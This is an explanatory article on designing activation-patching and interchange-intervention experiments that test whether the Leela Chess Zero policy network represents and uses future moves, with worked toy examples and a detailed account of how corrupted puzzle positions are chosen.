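# Designing counterfactual interventions that test for look-ahead in game-playing networks

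## Background: the chess network, the puzzle and the patch

A game-playing neural network looks ahead when it chooses its present move using an internal representation of specific later moves. Conventional chess programs look ahead explicitly, by playing out many continuations, scoring the resulting positions, and picking the move that leads to the best one. A network can play strong chess without this explicit search. It passes the position once through a fixed stack of layers and outputs a probability for every legal move. During that pass it may compute later moves, or it may respond only to features of the current position, much as an experienced player recognises a typical attack at a glance. Either process can produce the same strong move, so the move alone doesn't show which one the network used.

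Researchers therefore intervene inside the network. They run it on the original position and on a slightly altered one, copy some of its activations (the numbers its layers compute) from the altered run into the original run, and measure the effect on the chosen move. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) used this method on the chess network Leela Chess Zero. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) and *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2026) reuse that network and much of the method.

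The claim is only that the network looks ahead, which Jenner (2024) distinguishes from search in a forum post with the same title as the paper. Search would mean comparing several lines of play, and the experiments cover only positions with one clearly best line. A network could look ahead without searching by following a single promising line and, if that line turned out badly, falling back on some safe move by rule of thumb. The experiments also do not show the order of the computation. As Jenner explained to Filan in *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, an interview from December 2024, the network might start from a desirable checkmate and work back to the move that prepares it, or start from each candidate move and work forward to its follow-ups.

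### The policy network of Leela Chess Zero

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess engine modelled on DeepMind's AlphaZero. The full engine combines a network with Monte Carlo tree search, which uses the network's move probabilities to decide which continuations to explore. To test for look-ahead within the network, researchers switch off the search and keep the policy network, which turns a position into move probabilities. This network is strong on its own. A bot using only a slightly smaller Leela policy network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess, well below the best humans but far above most amateurs.

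The network learned from the results of searches that an earlier Leela had run. Sandmann and colleagues describe the training target for each position as the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The network therefore learned to reproduce the outcome of explicit look-ahead, but the target doesn't determine how it does so. A large enough stock of patterns would earn the same score as look-ahead if it predicted the search results equally well.

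The network is a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, with 15 layers and 24 attention heads in each. Jenner and colleagues report 109 million parameters and Sandmann and colleagues report about 95 million for the same network, but the difference doesn't affect the tests. While a language model splits text into tokens, roughly word fragments, Leela has 64 tokens, one for each square of the board. Each square's token starts with a code for the piece on it, some information shared by the whole board (castling rights, for example) and a fixed list of the squares that some piece could reach from there in one move.

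From then on, each square has its own vector of 768 numbers, called the residual stream, which every layer updates. Attention heads move information between squares. Each head assigns a weight, called an attention entry, to every ordered pair of squares, so there are 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries per head and about 1.5 million across all 360 heads. Information can flow from any square to any other, whereas in most language models a token receives information only from itself and earlier tokens.

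The output stage, called the policy head, scores a move from two squares only: the source square, where the piece starts, and the target square, where it lands. It computes one vector **a** from the final residual stream at the source square *s*, another vector **b** from the final residual stream at the target square *t*, and multiplies them:

score(*s* → *t*) = **a**ₛ · **b**ₜ

Apart from some extra handling for pawn promotion, this covers every possible move. The network then discards the illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities.

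The original network receives the current position and the seven before it. Anyone who edited a position would therefore have to invent a plausible game leading up to it, so before they began, Jenner and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the network to work without the history. The copy plays as well as the original.

### Why one token per square helps

Because of this layout, what the network holds at h4 after layer 10 is a specific set of 768 numbers, which a researcher can overwrite while leaving the other 63 squares unchanged at that layer. Not every chess network allows this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes the wider family of designs to which Leela belongs and contrasts that family with two other models, Allie and Maia-2. Allie represents a position by the sequence of moves leading to it, and Maia-2's tokens are channels of an image-style network, each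 spread over the whole board, so neither model has a token that stands for h4.

The policy head adds a second advantage because it computes a move's score from only the network's final representations of the squares where the move starts and ends. If information about any other square affects the score, it must have reached one of those two squares earlier in the network, and researchers can look for the route.

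The layout gives each square a slot, but it does not ensure that the slot holds information about that square, since after a single round of attention the vector at h4 can carry information from any square. Leela also has a module, smolgen, that compresses the whole board into one summary and uses it to adjust all the attention weights. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network stores a *future* move on the squares of that move. They reasoned from the policy head that if the network reads the present move off its source and target squares, it may store later moves the same way. If the guess is wrong for some kind of position, a test aimed at those squares would find nothing even if the network were looking ahead.

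### Knight to g6

The running example is a puzzle from Jenner and colleagues. Chess players name squares by column (a to h) and row (1 to 8). It is White's turn, and the black king stands in the corner on h8, behind a pawn on h7. The only winning move is knight to g6, which gives check. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the pawn. This moves the pawn off the h-file, the king's column, and White's rook then moves from d4 to h4 and delivers checkmate.

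Below, a "move" is one turn by one side, which chess players call a ply. The 1st move here is White's knight move, the 2nd is Black's capture, and the 3rd is the rook move. Together they form the principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides from the given position. The target square is g6 for the 1st and 2nd moves and h4 for the 3rd.

Moving the knight to g6 loses a knight unless the rook mate follows, so the move is good only because of what happens at h4 two moves later. But h4 is neither the source nor the target of the knight move, and the policy head does not use it when scoring that move. If the activations at h4 midway through the network affect the choice of knight to g6, look-ahead is an obvious possible explanation.

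A commenter under Jenner's post argued that, instead of looking ahead, the network could have learned the whole combination as a pattern. It would first learn that knight to g6 is often good when the king is on h8, a white piece covers g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. Over time it would add exceptions, such as a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check, or a black knight on g2 that guards h4. Such a network would also need to keep track of h4, so damage to h4 would spoil its choice too. The commenter added that they would play this move instantly in a blitz game, without calculating.

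Jenner replied that the two accounts lie on a continuum. At one end is a rule memorised for these exact squares. A slightly more general rule also works when the board is mirrored, and a much more general one handles any blocked checkmate by a rook. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, citing attention heads that seem to do the same job across a broad range of positions. The commenter was not persuaded and held that real look-ahead should work on combinations unlike any in the training data. That standard is stricter than the definition used here, which requires only that the network represent specific later moves and use them.

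### Activation patching

To test whether the network uses the information it stores at h4, a researcher replaces only the activations there. The replacements should be activations the network might really compute, so the researcher takes them from a second run of the same network on a slightly different position.

1. **Clean run.** Feed the network the original, "clean" position and record the probability of knight to g6.
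2. **Corrupted run.** Feed it a "corrupted" position, a copy with one small change (here on the square h6) after which knight to g6 is no longer right. Store all the activations.
3. **Copy.** Start the clean position again and stop after some layer, say the tenth. Overwrite the 768 numbers at one square, say h4, with the numbers stored for the same square and layer in the corrupted run.
4. **Continue.** Let the remaining layers run as usual and record the new probability of knight to g6.

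Just after the copy, 63 squares still hold numbers computed from the clean position, and one holds numbers from the corrupted position. If the probability of the right move falls sharply, the overwritten numbers must have held information about the clean position that the later layers needed. The patch does not show what that information was. It could have been, for example, that the rook mates on h4 or that nothing guards h4.

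A patch that has no effect is harder to interpret. If a square's activations are the same in both runs, copying them from one run to the other changes nothing, so the test can detect only information that the chosen corruption altered. A null result may therefore mean either that the square holds no relevant information or that this particular corruption left the relevant information there unchanged.

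Ablation is similar to patching but cruder, because the researcher sets an activation or an attention entry to zero instead of replacing it with a value from another run.

### Log-odds reduction

The usual measure of a patch's effect is the fall in the log-odds of the right move. If the network gives that move probability *p*, its log-odds are the natural logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*). When Jenner and colleagues patched the 3rd move's target square in layer 10, the log-odds fell by 1.88 on average. A move at 50% has log-odds of 0, so a fall of that size would lower its log-odds to −1.88, which is a probability of about 13%.

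Log-odds suit this network because they follow directly from the move scores. Write *z* for the score of the right move and *zₘ* for the score of each other legal move *m*. Then

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *z* − log Σₘ exp(*zₘ*)

A patch can therefore lower the log-odds in two ways, by reducing the score of the right move or by raising the score of a rival. In the running example, the rook could go to h4 on the first move, and the policy head computes that move's score partly from h4. A patch on h4 late in the network might therefore lower the log-odds of knight to g6 only by raising the score of the premature rook move. The log-odds alone do not distinguish the two effects.

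### Why decoding a future move is not enough

There is a more direct way to ask whether the network represents the 3rd move, which is to try to read it off. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's activations to predict something, in this case the target square of the 3rd move. Jenner and colleagues used a bilinear probe. It takes the residual-stream vector **h** at the 1st move's target square (g6 in the example), compares it with the vector at every square *y* on the board, and picks the square with the highest score:

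score(*y*) = (*U* **h**_y) · (*V* **h**_g6) + *c*

The matrices *U* and *V* and the constant *c* are learned from 70% of the puzzles, and the probe is tested on the remaining 30%. After layer 12, the probe predicted the right square in 92% of cases. The same kind of probe, trained on a copy of the network with random weights, was right in 15%. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the experiment on the original network with its game history and got 90% accuracy on puzzles that the network solves.

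These figures are high, even for puzzles that the experimenters picked for having one predictable continuation. But the network may not use the information that a probe extracts from it. The random-weight comparison rules out only that the probe works everything out from the raw position. A trained network might well compute which squares a rook can safely reach, which is useful for many purposes, and the probe could combine such information into a "future move" that the network itself never computes.

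Evidence from the same network shows that being able to decode information does not mean the network uses it. Cruz found that probes can recover information about the opponent's moves, but patching did not show conclusively that this information affects the choice of move. Sandmann and colleagues trained probes on what they call forgotten puzzles, where the solution is the top move at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Given the correct 1st move, the probe still recovered the 3rd move's target in up to 79% of cases, even though the network played a different move.

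Jenner told Filan that he would be "pretty worried" about any mechanistic claim based on the probe alone. Using the probe to intervene on the network did not help much. Subtracting the direction the probe had found often damaged the network's play, but arbitrary changes to the activations could do about as much damage.

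## What a look-ahead hypothesis predicts when activations are swapped

If overwriting the activations at h4 makes the network less likely to play knight to g6, then they held information the network used to choose that move. To find out what that information was, a researcher has to predict, before the swap, how the network will respond if h4 holds the coming rook move and how it will respond if h4 holds something else. The method comes from research on causal abstraction, the theory of when a simple algorithm correctly describes how a more complicated system works.

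### Interchange interventions

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, *x*, *y* and *z*. A person might add *x* and *y* first and then add *z*. We can't tell from the network's answers whether it does the same, because every order of addition gives the same total.

1. Write the hypothesis as a small program with named variables, called a causal model. Here it has one intermediate variable, *S* = *x* + *y*, and its output is *S* + *z*.
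2. Choose the site in the network, meaning a particular set of activations, that supposedly holds *S*. This pairing of a variable with a site is the alignment.
3. Choose two inputs. The network will process the base input, and the source input will supply the replacement. Take the base (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6).
4. Make the swap in the causal model to get the predicted output. Keep the base, but give *S* the value it has on the source, which is 4 + 5 = 9. Adding the base's *z* gives 12, where the base alone would give 6.
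5. Make the same swap in the network. Run it on the base, overwrite the site with the activations from the source run, and check whether the output is 12.

An interchange intervention is an activation patch whose effect the hypothesis predicts. In the chess experiments, activations from the corrupted position (the source) are patched into the network's run on the clean position (the base).

This example also shows how a pair of inputs can fail to distinguish two hypotheses. Suppose the site held *y* + *z* instead, and the network added *x* afterwards. The swap would then give 1 + 5 + 6, which is again 12. With the source (4, 5, 7), the swap gives 12 if the site holds *x* + *y* but 13 if it holds *y* + *z*. Geiger and colleagues require the prediction to hold for all pairs of inputs, so the wrong hypothesis would fail their full test. A chess researcher who makes only one corrupted copy of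 each puzzle could miss such an error.

Jenner and colleagues mention interchange interventions as a technique similar to their own patching. The main difference is how specifically the experimenter predicts the result beforehand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition to locate mechanisms in language models, describes both styles. In one track, patches push a model towards the opposite answer to find the components that matter. In the other, patches manipulate one specific concept, and a causal variable passes only if intervening on it has the same effect as intervening on the matching component. For this second style, *MIB* (2025), the benchmark behind the competition, gives each pair of inputs a "counterfactual label", the output that the hypothesised algorithm would produce after the swap. Most of the chess patches are closer to the first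 style, because they test the prediction that the right move will lose probability, which is weaker than predicting the output itself.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

The usual score is the share of swaps after which the network does what the causal model predicts. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, define it over all ordered pairs of a base *b* and a source *s*. With *N* possible inputs,

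accuracy = (1/*N*²) Σ_b Σ_s [ model(*b*, variable from *s*) = network(*b*, site from *s*) ]

where the square bracket counts 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 if they don't. The order matters because swapping from *s* into *b* is a different experiment from swapping from *b* into *s*. When there are too many pairs to run, researchers sample them.

A network can give the right answer every time and still fall short on this score. In the example that Geiger, Wu and colleagues use, a tiny network computes "and": it should output true only if both of its inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, are 1. It has two internal units,

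*h*₁ = 0.45*x*₁ + 0.05*x*₂
*h*₂ = 0.05*x*₁ + 0.5*x*₂

and it outputs true when *h*₁ + *h*₂ is greater than 1. Two 1s give 1.05, and no other input gets above 0.55, so the network is never wrong. The causal model says that *h*₁ stands for the first input and *h*₂ for the second. Now take the base (0, 1) and the source (1, 0), and swap *h*₁. According to the causal model both inputs now count as 1, so the output should be true. But the network adds 0.45 and 0.5, gets 0.95, and outputs false. It had been relying on the small contribution that each unit receives from the other input. Of the 32 swaps, 16 for each unit, six fail in this way, and the accuracy is 81.25%.

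The score also depends on which pairs of base and source inputs it includes. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines accuracy as an average over a probability distribution of interventions, which the researcher must supply. If the base and the source are always the same input, for instance, the score measures only whether the network and the causal model agree on ordinary inputs. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) points out that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate, so in chess the experimenter must decide which corrupted positions to include.

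If the score were 100% over all pairs, the causal model would exactly describe the network's behaviour under these swaps. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes this as unlikely for networks trained on complex tasks, so researchers use graded scores.

### Look-ahead and its rival as causal models

For the running example, the look-ahead hypothesis needs one intermediate variable:

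position → *L* → 1st move

*L* is true if the knight sacrifice leads to the rook's mate on h4. The network plays the sacrifice when *L* is true and another move otherwise. The alignment pairs *L* with the residual stream at h4 in a middle layer, based on the guess that Leela stores a future move on that move's squares.

This model predicts that if the base is the clean position and *L* is false in the source, the swap should stop the sacrifice. If *L* is false in the base and true in the source, the swap should make the network sacrifice a knight on a board where the sacrifice loses.

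In the rival model, the site holds a feature of the present board:

position → *F* → 1st move
position → everything else → 1st move

*F* might be the fact that a white rook has a clear path to h4. A network that had learned the combination as a pattern could use *F* together with other such facts elsewhere, without representing the rook's mating move. Overwriting a true *F* with a false one would stop the sacrifice in that network too. Both models therefore predict the main result of the chess patches, a fall in the probability of knight to g6.

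In the interview with Filan, Jenner said that the interventions are more robust than the probe but "less obviously about look-ahead", and that it takes an argument to connect them to future moves. He argued that some interventions have far larger effects than comparable ones elsewhere, and that he and his co-authors could think of no explanation besides look-ahead. He added that it is hard to be sure there isn't one.

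### Two preconditions and sixteen swaps

A toy version with only two facts about the board shows how a present feature can be mistaken for a future move. Let *A* be "the h-file opens" and *B* be "a rook can reach h4". The rook mates next only if both hold, so *L* = *A* and *B*. The network sacrifices if and only if *L* is true. Suppose the four possible inputs are equally likely. Each can serve as the base or the source, which gives 16 ordered pairs.

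If the site holds *L*, then after a swap the network should sacrifice exactly when *L* is true in the source, regardless of the base. Such a site scores 16 out of 16.

Swapping activations at a site the network doesn't use changes nothing, so the network still does what the base calls for. This matches the prediction whenever *L* has the same value in the base and the source. *L* is true in only one of the four inputs, so of the 16 pairs, it is true in both members of 1 and false in both members of 9. The unused site therefore scores 10/16, or 62.5%, overall, but 0 on the six pairs where *L* differs.

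Geiger, Lu and colleagues guard against this in their experiments by singling out "impactful" pairs, for which the swap changes the causal model's output. In the toy example, these are the six pairs where *L* differs.

A site that stores only *A* is harder to detect. The network reads *A* from this site and *B* from somewhere else, and sacrifices if both are true. After a swap, it combines the source's *A* with the base's *B*. The table compares the result with the look-ahead model's prediction.

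| | Base: *A* and *B* true | Base: only *A* true | Base: only *B* true | Base: neither true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source: *A* and *B* true (predicted: sacrifice) | match | mismatch | match | mismatch |
| Source: only *A* true (predicted: no sacrifice) | mismatch | match | mismatch | match |
| Source: only *B* true (predicted: no sacrifice) | match | match | match | match |
| Source: neither true (predicted: no sacrifice) | match | match | match | match |

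The site scores 12/16, or 75%, although it holds no information about whether a rook can reach h4. In one of the mismatches, only *B* is true in the base and only *A* is true in the source. The swap combines *A* from the source with *B* from the base, so the network sacrifices even though the sacrifice is wrong in both positions.

Keeping only the six pairs where *L* differs lowers the score to 3/6, which makes the site look like a noisy version of *L*. It is actually a perfect version of something else, as the pairs that change one fact at a time show:

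- When *B* is true throughout and only *A* changes, there are two pairs, one in each direction. The site matches the prediction in both, for a score of 100%.
- When *A* is true throughout and only *B* changes, there are again two pairs. The site fails on both and scores 0%.

An experimenter who built every corrupted position by keeping the h-file closed would see only the 100%. On those pairs *A* and *L* always have the same value, so no number of them can distinguish a site that stores the future rook move from one that stores a single precondition of it.

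The choice of positions can unintentionally have the same effect. Suppose that *A* is still true half the time, independently of *B*, but that a rook can reach h4 in 90% of the positions. The site that stores only *A* now fails only when *A* is true in the source and *B* differs between the two positions, which happens in 0.5 × 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of pairs. Its accuracy rises from 75% to 91%, while that of the unused site drops to about 51%. The gap between them now looks like strong evidence for *L*, even though only the mix of positions has changed.

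In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in a trained network. They trained a small language model to evaluate the formula (*o*₁ and *o*₂) or *o*₃, where each *o* is a simple comparison between input symbols and is true half the time. The model was right on 99.7% of test inputs. They then searched for sites that might hold the final answer and found one, about halfway through the network, with an interchange intervention accuracy of about 0.78.

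To see where the site succeeded, the researchers grouped the inputs by whether swaps between them came out as predicted. The largest group in which they did consisted mostly of inputs where "*o*₁ and *o*₂" was false. On those inputs the answer to the whole formula is *o*₃, so a site that tracks only *o*₃ looks as if it holds the whole answer. If the three comparisons are independent, such a site would score about 0.81 on random pairs, which is close to the measured score and fits this explanation.

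### Choosing swaps on which the hypotheses disagree

The remedy is to choose swaps for which the rival hypotheses make different predictions. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a procedure. The experimenter lists the candidate causal models that fit the data collected without interventions, runs an intervention for which at least two of them predict different results, and discards those whose predictions were wrong. The experimenter repeats the last two steps until no feasible intervention separates the remaining candidates.

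More ordinary data can't replace counterfactual interventions. In one experiment, researchers trained networks on 60,000 images of three handwritten digits, in which the colour of the ink went along with the size of the digit. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind. But when the researchers edited a single digit, the networks disagreed with the labels based on shape in 26% of cases, as often as labels based purely on colour did. The original images could not have exposed this, because shape and colour always agreed in them.

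In the toy example, each swap starts from the clean position, where *A* and *B* are both true and the network sacrifices. The table shows the network's move after each swap under four hypotheses about what the site holds.

| The site holds | Source with only *A* false | Source with only *B* false | Source with both false |
|---|---|---|---|
| *L* | no sacrifice | no sacrifice | no sacrifice |
| only *A* | no sacrifice | sacrifice | no sacrifice |
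| only *B* | sacrifice | no sacrifice | no sacrifice |
| nothing relevant | sacrifice | sacrifice | sacrifice |

Each candidate has a different pattern across the first two columns, so those two swaps are enough to tell all four apart. The corruption in the last column breaks both preconditions at once, so it rules out only the site that holds nothing relevant and cannot distinguish the other three.

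In the running example, the corruption is on h6, between h4 and the black king. A piece there would keep the h-file blocked but leave the rook free to reach h4, so it would break only *A*. If the patch then stops the sacrifice, the site may hold *L* or only *A*. A second corruption would have to stop the rook without changing the h-file, for example with a pawn on f4, in the rook's path from d4. If copying the activations at h4 from that position also stops the sacrifice, the site does not hold only *A*.

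Real positions have more than two preconditions; White's control of g8 is one in the running example. With *n* preconditions, a site could hold any of 2ⁿ combinations, but *n* corruptions that each break exactly one precondition are enough to identify which. This works because the network stops choosing the sacrifice only when the site holds the precondition that the corruption broke.

This works only if the true account is among the candidates. Khanzadeh and colleagues tested a case where it wasn't, using a network that bypassed a unit that every candidate relied on. Their procedure could certify agreement that did not exist, and twenty additional random interventions refuted 69% of those certificates. For chess, this is a reason to add some random swaps to the designed ones, since nobody can list every feature a 15-layer network might compute from a board.

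A perfect score is still compatible with two other explanations. In the first, the site holds *A* and *B* separately, and a later layer combines them to work out that the rook mates. Copying the whole site brings over both facts from the source, so the network sacrifices exactly when *L* is true there, and the site scores 16 out of 16. Detecting this would require swapping *A* without *B* inside the same site. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* offers a method for such swaps, which rotates the activation vector into new coordinates and exchanges only some of them.

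The other rival explanation is a memorised pattern that covers every precondition. In a forced line, the present board fully determines whether the rook mates next, so a complete enough pattern is true in exactly the same positions as *L*. A swap at one site tests how the stored value affects the move, but cannot show how the network arrived at that value. Testing that requires a causal model with more steps, such as a variable for Black's capture that comes before *L* and influences it. Each added step has its own site and predicted swaps. The evidence is thinnest here, since patching has not shown a clear causal role for the opponent's reply.

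### Represented, used, compared

Three claims about a network are easy to confuse but require different evidence: that it *represents* a future move, that it *uses* this representation to choose its present move, and that it *compares* several lines of play.

A probe gives evidence only about whether the network represents the move, not whether it uses that representation. Geiger, Lu and colleagues studied this difference in a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They looked for the sites that hold the logical relation between two noun phrases in the sentences. Probes could recover the relation from nearly every site tested, but swapping activations identified only a few sites where the relation affected the model's answer as the causal model predicted.

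A successful interchange intervention is evidence that the network both represents the future move and uses it, because swapping the value must change the network's output as swapping *L* changes the causal model's. But a network can use a future move and still choose a different move from the one it supports. Sandmann and colleagues found that patching the 3rd move's target square lowers the log-odds of the solution even in forgotten puzzles, where the network plays a different move. The future move still supports the solution in these puzzles, but late layers shift the output towards safer moves. When the researchers steered activations away from this bias towards safety, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

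For such positions the rule "sacrifice if and only if *L*" is false, and a causal model would need a second variable for the network's preference for safe moves. Without that variable, a swap could fail to produce the predicted move even though the site held *L* and the network used it. Both Geiger, Lu and colleagues and Li and colleagues avoid part of this problem by testing only inputs that their networks get right, so their results don't cover inputs the networks get wrong.

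Jenner's definition of look-ahead requires only that the network represent future moves and use those representations. He told Filan that he would ideally have found a clear search tree inside the network, but "had to settle for something much broader". Filan suggested a weaker reading, in which the network only has a sense of the *kind* of thing it tends to do later and prepares for that. Jenner replied that the experiments concern specific moves. He also said that he and his colleagues based the definition more on what they could show than on any theory of which kinds of planning matter.

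Search requires a different causal model. With two candidate lines it would have a variable for the value of each, *V*₁ and *V*₂, and the first move would be the opening move of whichever line has the higher value:

position → *V*₁, *V*₂ → 1st move of the better line

In a puzzle with one good line, this model and the simpler one built on *L* predict the same result for what most chess patches measure. If a patch corrupts the stored information about the winning line, the network should stop playing that line's first move. The two models differ in what they predict it will play instead. A network that compares lines should switch to the next best line, while a network that follows a single line may play any move that looks safe. Cruz has begun to test the prediction about comparing lines, using positions that offer two good lines.

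## Building a corrupted position that changes only the future line

An experimenter can switch off a single fact about the board in a toy model, but can change a real chess position only by adding, removing or moving pieces, each of which affects many facts at once.

In the running example, the ideal corrupted position would differ from the clean one only in that the rook no longer mates on h4. Knight to g6 would still be legal and give check, Black would still have to take the knight, and the sacrifice would look just as good at first sight. If the network then no longer chose the sacrifice, the later moves would have to be the reason.

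No corrupted position changes only the future line, because changing the line requires changing the board, and the network can respond to that change directly. A single pawn blocks a file, a rank and two diagonals, attacks up to two squares, can become a target and alters the material count. The experimenter therefore has to settle for a change that affects the choice of move mostly through the later moves.

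The change also has to be small. When Jenner and colleagues patched in activations from other random puzzles, many parts of the network seemed important, so the test didn't single out any of them. Small changes made by hand worked much better, as long as they altered the best move in a way that wasn't obvious. The researchers then automated the search for such changes.

### The procedure

The search uses Leela, the strong network under study, and Little Demon 2, a weak convolutional network with 390,000 parameters, roughly 280 times fewer than Leela. An earlier selection step kept only puzzles in which Little Demon 2 gives the right move a probability of at most 10%. For each clean position, Jenner and colleagues proceed as follows.

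1. Make a separate copy of the board for every possible single change of three kinds: add a pawn of either colour on an empty square, remove a pawn, or move any other piece to an empty square.
2. Discard illegal boards, such as those where it is White's turn and Black is already in check.
3. Keep a board only if the strong network now gives the original right move less than 10%.
4. Discard the board if the weak model's log-odds for that move have fallen by more than 0.2.
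5. Discard the board if the strong network rates it as clearly better for the player to move. Besides its move probabilities, Leela estimates how likely the player is to win, draw or lose. Subtracting the chance of losing from the chance of winning gives a rating of the position, which may rise by at most 0.1.
6. From the boards that are left, choose the one that changes the weak model's move probabilities least.

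A typical position yields a few hundred candidates. With 20 pieces on the board, half of them pawns, there are 10 pawns to remove, at most 88 ways to add one and up to 440 ways to move a piece. Most candidates are piece moves. These are also the messiest changes, because they open lines through the square the piece leaves and close lines through the square where it lands. Jenner and colleagues left out other changes, such as moving a pawn or adding a knight, to keep the search manageable. The three kinds they allowed almost always produced a usable corruption.

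### What each filter prevents

An illegal board never occurs in play, so the network's activations on it may be unlike any it normally computes. Patching them in could make the network miss the right move for that reason alone.

The 10% limit removes changes that don't matter. If the network still chooses knight to g6 on the corrupted board, both runs give the same answer and we wouldn't expect a patch to change it. Every puzzle in the dataset starts with the right move at 50% or more, so a board that passes lowers the strong network's log-odds for that move by at least 2.2. Copying the activations of all 64 squares at once would reproduce essentially all of that drop, and patching the squares one at a time can then show where it comes from.

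This filter uses the network's output and no chess analysis, so it can't distinguish a board where the sacrifice fails from one where the sacrifice still wins but the network no longer finds it.

The weak-model filter is meant to catch changes that make the first move bad for an obvious reason. Jenner and colleagues give the example of an enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece will land. A fall of 0.2 in log-odds is small, lowering a move's probability from 10% to 8.3%. An accepted change must therefore move the strong network's log-odds at least eleven times as far as it lowers the weak model's.

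The same filter also keeps the first move legal, although no separate rule requires it. Suppose a candidate moves a black rook so that it checks the white king. White must respond to the check, so the sacrifice is usually illegal. An illegal move has probability zero, so its log-odds are negative infinity and the candidate fails the filter.

A move can also stop being best because another move has become better. If the corruption puts Black's queen where White can take it for nothing, the network may prefer the capture even though the original combination still works. A patch from that board would carry information about the free capture, and the experimenter would mistake its effect for that of a broken combination. The limit on improvement is meant to exclude such boards.

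But the filter can't do this everywhere. The difference between the win and loss probabilities never exceeds 1, so when the network already rates the clean position above 0.9, no change can improve it by more than 0.1 and the filter lets everything through. The weak model then has to be the safeguard. It too would probably put high probability on taking the queen, which would leave less for its other moves.

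### Choosing the least conspicuous change

The last step compares the weak model's full list of move probabilities on the two boards. Write *P*(*m*) for the probability of move *m* on the clean board, *Q*(*m*) for its probability on the corrupted board, and *R*(*m*) for the average of the two. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is

JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ Σₘ *P*(*m*) log(*P*(*m*)/*R*(*m*)) + ½ Σₘ *Q*(*m*) log(*Q*(*m*)/*R*(*m*))

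The Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two lists of move probabilities is 0 when the lists are identical and reaches its maximum, about 0.69 with natural logarithms, when they have no move in common. Because it compares each list with their average, it stays finite even if a move is legal on only one of the boards, as often happens when the corruption adds or removes pawns.

Suppose the weak model gives the sacrifice 2% on the clean board and two quiet moves 60% and 38%. One corrupted board changes these to 2%, 58% and 40%, a divergence of about 0.0002. Another changes them to 2%, 30% and 68%, a divergence of about 0.047. Both boards pass the 0.2 limit because the sacrifice stays at 2%. The procedure picks the first board, which has the lower divergence. On the second, the weak model's favourite move has changed, so something conspicuous must have happened elsewhere.

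The procedure sets no upper limit on the divergence, so if only crude changes pass the earlier filters, it still picks the least crude of them. A cap would remove those puzzles from the dataset, but the smaller sample might over-represent certain kinds of combination.

### The pawn on h6

In the running example, the procedure selected a change on h6. Jenner and colleagues mark the square without saying what changed there, but an added pawn is the only option that fits. The square must be empty in the clean position for the rook to give mate along the h-file, so there was no pawn to remove. Moving a piece would have changed two squares, and they mark only one.

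The legal moves that Sandmann and colleagues list for this puzzle show more of the position. White's queen is on b3, from where it covers g8 along the diagonal. The knight starts on f4, where it blocks the rook on d4 from reaching h4 on the first move, so the sacrifice also clears the rook's path. The only first move to h4 is a quiet advance of the pawn on h3, to which the network gives a probability of 4.8%. If a patch on h4 lowers the log-odds of the sacrifice by making a rival move to that square more likely, the rival must be this pawn advance.

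Adding a black pawn on h6 produces a corrupted position about as close to the ideal as chess allows. The first two moves go as before, and the rook can still go to h4. But the new pawn stands between the rook and the king, so the rook doesn't give check, and White has lost a knight for nothing.

A white pawn on h6 would block the file equally well, but it would also attack g7, next to the black king, and give White threats that the clean position lacks, so the black pawn is the better choice. The table compares both changes with some others that the search rules allow.

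| Change | Effect on the line | Side effects |
|---|---|---|
| Add a black pawn on h6 | The h-file stays blocked, so the rook's move is not mate | The pawn attacks g5 |
| Add a white pawn on h6 | The same | The pawn attacks g7, beside the king |
| Add a white pawn on g4 | The rook can't reach h4 | The pawn attacks f5 and h5 |
| Add a black pawn on f7 | Black can take the knight with this pawn and keep the h-file closed | The pawn cuts off the queen, so the king can also escape to g8 |
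| Remove the black pawn on h7 | Black can't take the knight with a pawn, so the line already fails at the 2nd move | The king can escape to h7 |

The pawn on f7 is the obvious kind of change that the weak-model filter should catch, because it attacks the knight's landing square. It also breaks two preconditions of the mate at once, whereas the pawns on h6 and g4 break one each. (A pawn that blocks the rook has to stand on e4 or g4, since the knight occupies f4.)

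The procedure has no rule about which precondition to break, and it keeps only one corrupted board per puzzle. The change may block a file in one puzzle and guard a square or free the enemy king in another, so an average over 22,500 puzzles mixes different kinds of corruption.

The mixture also makes it harder to interpret the puzzles where patching does nothing. Jenner told Filan that some puzzles show no effect even after the filtering. He and his colleagues had examined some of these by hand and could explain each one away, though he conceded that this perhaps shouldn't convince readers. If researchers recorded which precondition each corruption breaks, they could check whether the failures cluster. For example, if patching h4 worked whenever the corruption blocked the h-file but failed whenever it freed the king, that would suggest that h4 stores information about the file and not the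 whole mate.

### When the right move already has a low probability

Sandmann and colleagues apply the same idea to 8,648 forgotten puzzles, looking for a small change that strongly affects the network's output but barely affects a weaker model. The 10% limit can't define a strong effect here, because the network's final choice in a forgotten puzzle is a move other than the solution. In the paper's opening example, the solution has a probability of 5.8%, so it would satisfy the limit even on the clean board.

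The criterion therefore has to be relative to the move's starting probability. Jenner's limit ensures that the odds of the right move fall by a factor of at least nine, from even or better to less than 1 to 9. For a move that starts at 5.8%, the same factor would require a fall to about 0.7%.

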